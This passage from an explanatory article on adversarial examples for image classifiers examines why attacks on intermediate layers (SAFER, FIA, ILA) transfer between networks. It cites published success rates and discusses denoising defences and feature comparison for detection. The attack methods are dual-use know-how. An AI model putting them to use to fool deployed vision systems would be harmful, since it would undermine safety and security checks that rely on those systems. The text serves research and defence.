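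The next table shows averages of the published success rates for perturbations made with Inception v3. FIA is an older attack with the same kind of objective, but it uses copies of the image with randomly masked pixels.

| Attack | Four ordinary convolutional networks (%) | Three adversarially trained networks (%) | Five vision transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score with momentum | 38.7 | 13.0 | 16.9 |
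| FIA | 76.8 | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| SAFER | 82.5 | 44.4 | 51.0 |

FIA already achieves most of the improvement over the score attack. SAFER's new way of making copies adds another 6 to 9 percentage points. Both attacks also differ from the score attack in weighting and averaging, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of layer choice separately by applying SAFER at successively deeper layers of Inception v3. Attack success rose with depth at first. It fell slightly beyond Conv4a for adversarially trained targets, and markedly beyond Mix6a for targets both with and without adversarial training. They chose Mix5b, which lies between these two layers.

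The recursion in the first section gives Conv4a, Mix5b and Mix6a receptive fields 23, 63 and 159 pixels wide, in an image 299 pixels wide. Mix5b is the first of the network's eleven inception blocks, so it is well before the middle by layer count. Its receptive field is similar in size to those of AlexNet's second convolution and the pooling step after it.

### Does the middle-layer explanation hold up?

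The claim about late layers is well supported. In the 2018 experiments, transfer fell sharply near the end of all four source networks. With GoogLeNet as the source, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 35.2 to 58.2 per cent when the attack moved by one inception block. Inkawhich and colleagues found that their small classifiers agreed much more closely with the source network's output just after the best layer, as one would expect if the later layers were adapting the features to that network.

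Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, tested more directly what makes the late layers specific to one network. They ran I-FGSM with one VGG-19 as the source and another as the target, and replaced parts of the source's backward pass with the target's. Transfer improved considerably when they used the target's pattern of active ReLUs in the later layers, and also when they used its output probabilities, which mattered more in the first steps. A perturbation that follows the source's gradient therefore depends partly on which late units are active in that network.

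Running the initial attack for too long can also reduce transfer. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, varied the number of I-FGSM steps before the middle-layer attack, using VGG-19 and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Transfer was best after about 10 steps, then declined. Without the middle-layer attack, more steps continued to help. They interpret the decline as overfitting to the source network. Their own attack combines the directions from all the steps.

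The explanation for early layers is less convincing, because attacking ResNet-18's first convolution worked better than attacking stage 1. SENet-18's accuracy was 34.7 per cent when the first convolution was attacked and 42.6 per cent when stage 1 was. If features simply became more tied to categories with depth until they stopped being shared, transfer should rise steadily from the first layer and then fall.

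GoogLeNet is a bigger exception. When it was the source, attacking an early pooling layer gave the best transfer, slightly better than attacking the block near the end that the disturbance curves selected. Attacking the layer just before that pooling layer left ResNet-18 with 58.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 34.3 per cent for the pooling layer itself. Max-pooling has no learned weights, so the features can't have become more closely tied to categories between the two layers. Perhaps the attack on the earlier layer partly targets activations that pooling then discards.

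Huang and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019. Their attack follows a direction found by I-FGSM, and they compared this direction at each layer with one estimated from a perturbation that fools several networks at once. The two directions were more similar at deeper layers. The layers that follow a deeper layer are also closer to linear, so following a single direction works better. But in the last layers, the source network's boundary between categories is straighter than the boundary that many networks would share, and they think this is why the attack transfers less well to other networks.

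Their experiments partly support this account. Starting from the multi-network perturbation helped most when they attacked early layers, as expected if I-FGSM's direction is poor there. But they made that perturbation with the same four networks they used for testing, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have. When they inserted extra layers near the end of ResNet-18, transfer from late layers declined less if the extra layers had nonlinear functions between them, which is harder to explain by shared features alone.

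Both accounts could be right, since late layers can be specific to one network and also too close to a weighted sum. Neither account identifies a depth that works for every network, and "middle" only loosely describes where transfer peaks. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the best layer for transfer in VGG-19 was the fourteenth of its 16 convolutions, which has a receptive field of 188 pixels, about three times the width of Mix5b's.

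The source network matters as much as the layer. Even at VGG-19's best layer, perturbations produced the chosen category in only 2.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for DenseNet-121 and 18 per cent for ResNet-50. Inkawhich and colleagues found that VGG-19's features separated the categories less clearly. In the SAFER tests, however, the similar VGG-16 was the strongest source, with success rates of at least 90 per cent on every convolutional target network. Those tests counted any misclassification as a success, so a network may be good for disrupting other networks' features but poor for imitating a particular category.

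### What a comparison of clean and perturbed features can reveal

Someone testing their own network can compare its activations for a clean photograph and the perturbed version at several depths. If the difference grows much faster with depth than it does for random noise of the same size, the perturbation exploits the network's filters. If evidence for a wrong category first appears in the last few layers, the perturbation probably depends on features specific to that network and is less likely to transfer to other networks than one that changes the evidence at every depth.

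A defender who receives a suspicious image usually has no clean copy, but could compare the image with a denoised version. Experiments by Liao and colleagues show that it matters which layer the denoiser was trained to restore. Their first denoiser was trained to minimise the pixel difference between the clean and denoised images. Others were trained to minimise the difference in the last convolutional layer or in the category scores. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy with each denoiser.

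| Difference minimised in | Clean images (%) | Attack made with Inception v3, ε = 16 (%) | Attack made with Inception v4, ε = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Pixels | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Last convolutional layer | 76.1 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Category scores | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

The denoiser trained on category scores left more noise in the pixels than the attack had added, yet the network classified most of the denoised images correctly. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added changes of its own that pushed the classification back towards the right answer.

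These attacks didn't take the denoiser into account, and an attacker who knew about it could include it in the search. In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested a defence of this kind against perturbations made with Inception v3 alone. The score attack with momentum succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time, and SAFER, which attacks a middle layer, succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time. The defence stopped most of both, but how well it resisted the score attack didn't reliably indicate how well it would resist an attack on a middle layer.

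The size of the change in one middle layer can also be misleading. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, the Intermediate Level Attack produced a large change whose direction differed slightly from the intended one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Smaller changes that kept to the intended direction damaged the target more. The two networks shared their early layers, so the difference in direction alone accounts for the difference in damage. An analyst should therefore measure both the size of a change and its effect on later layers.

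If we look only at the last layer, we can see that the scores have changed but not where the change began, so we can't distinguish a perturbation that altered shared features from one that exploited a few late units. We also miss input changes that don't affect the scores, such as those studied in work on excessive invariance.
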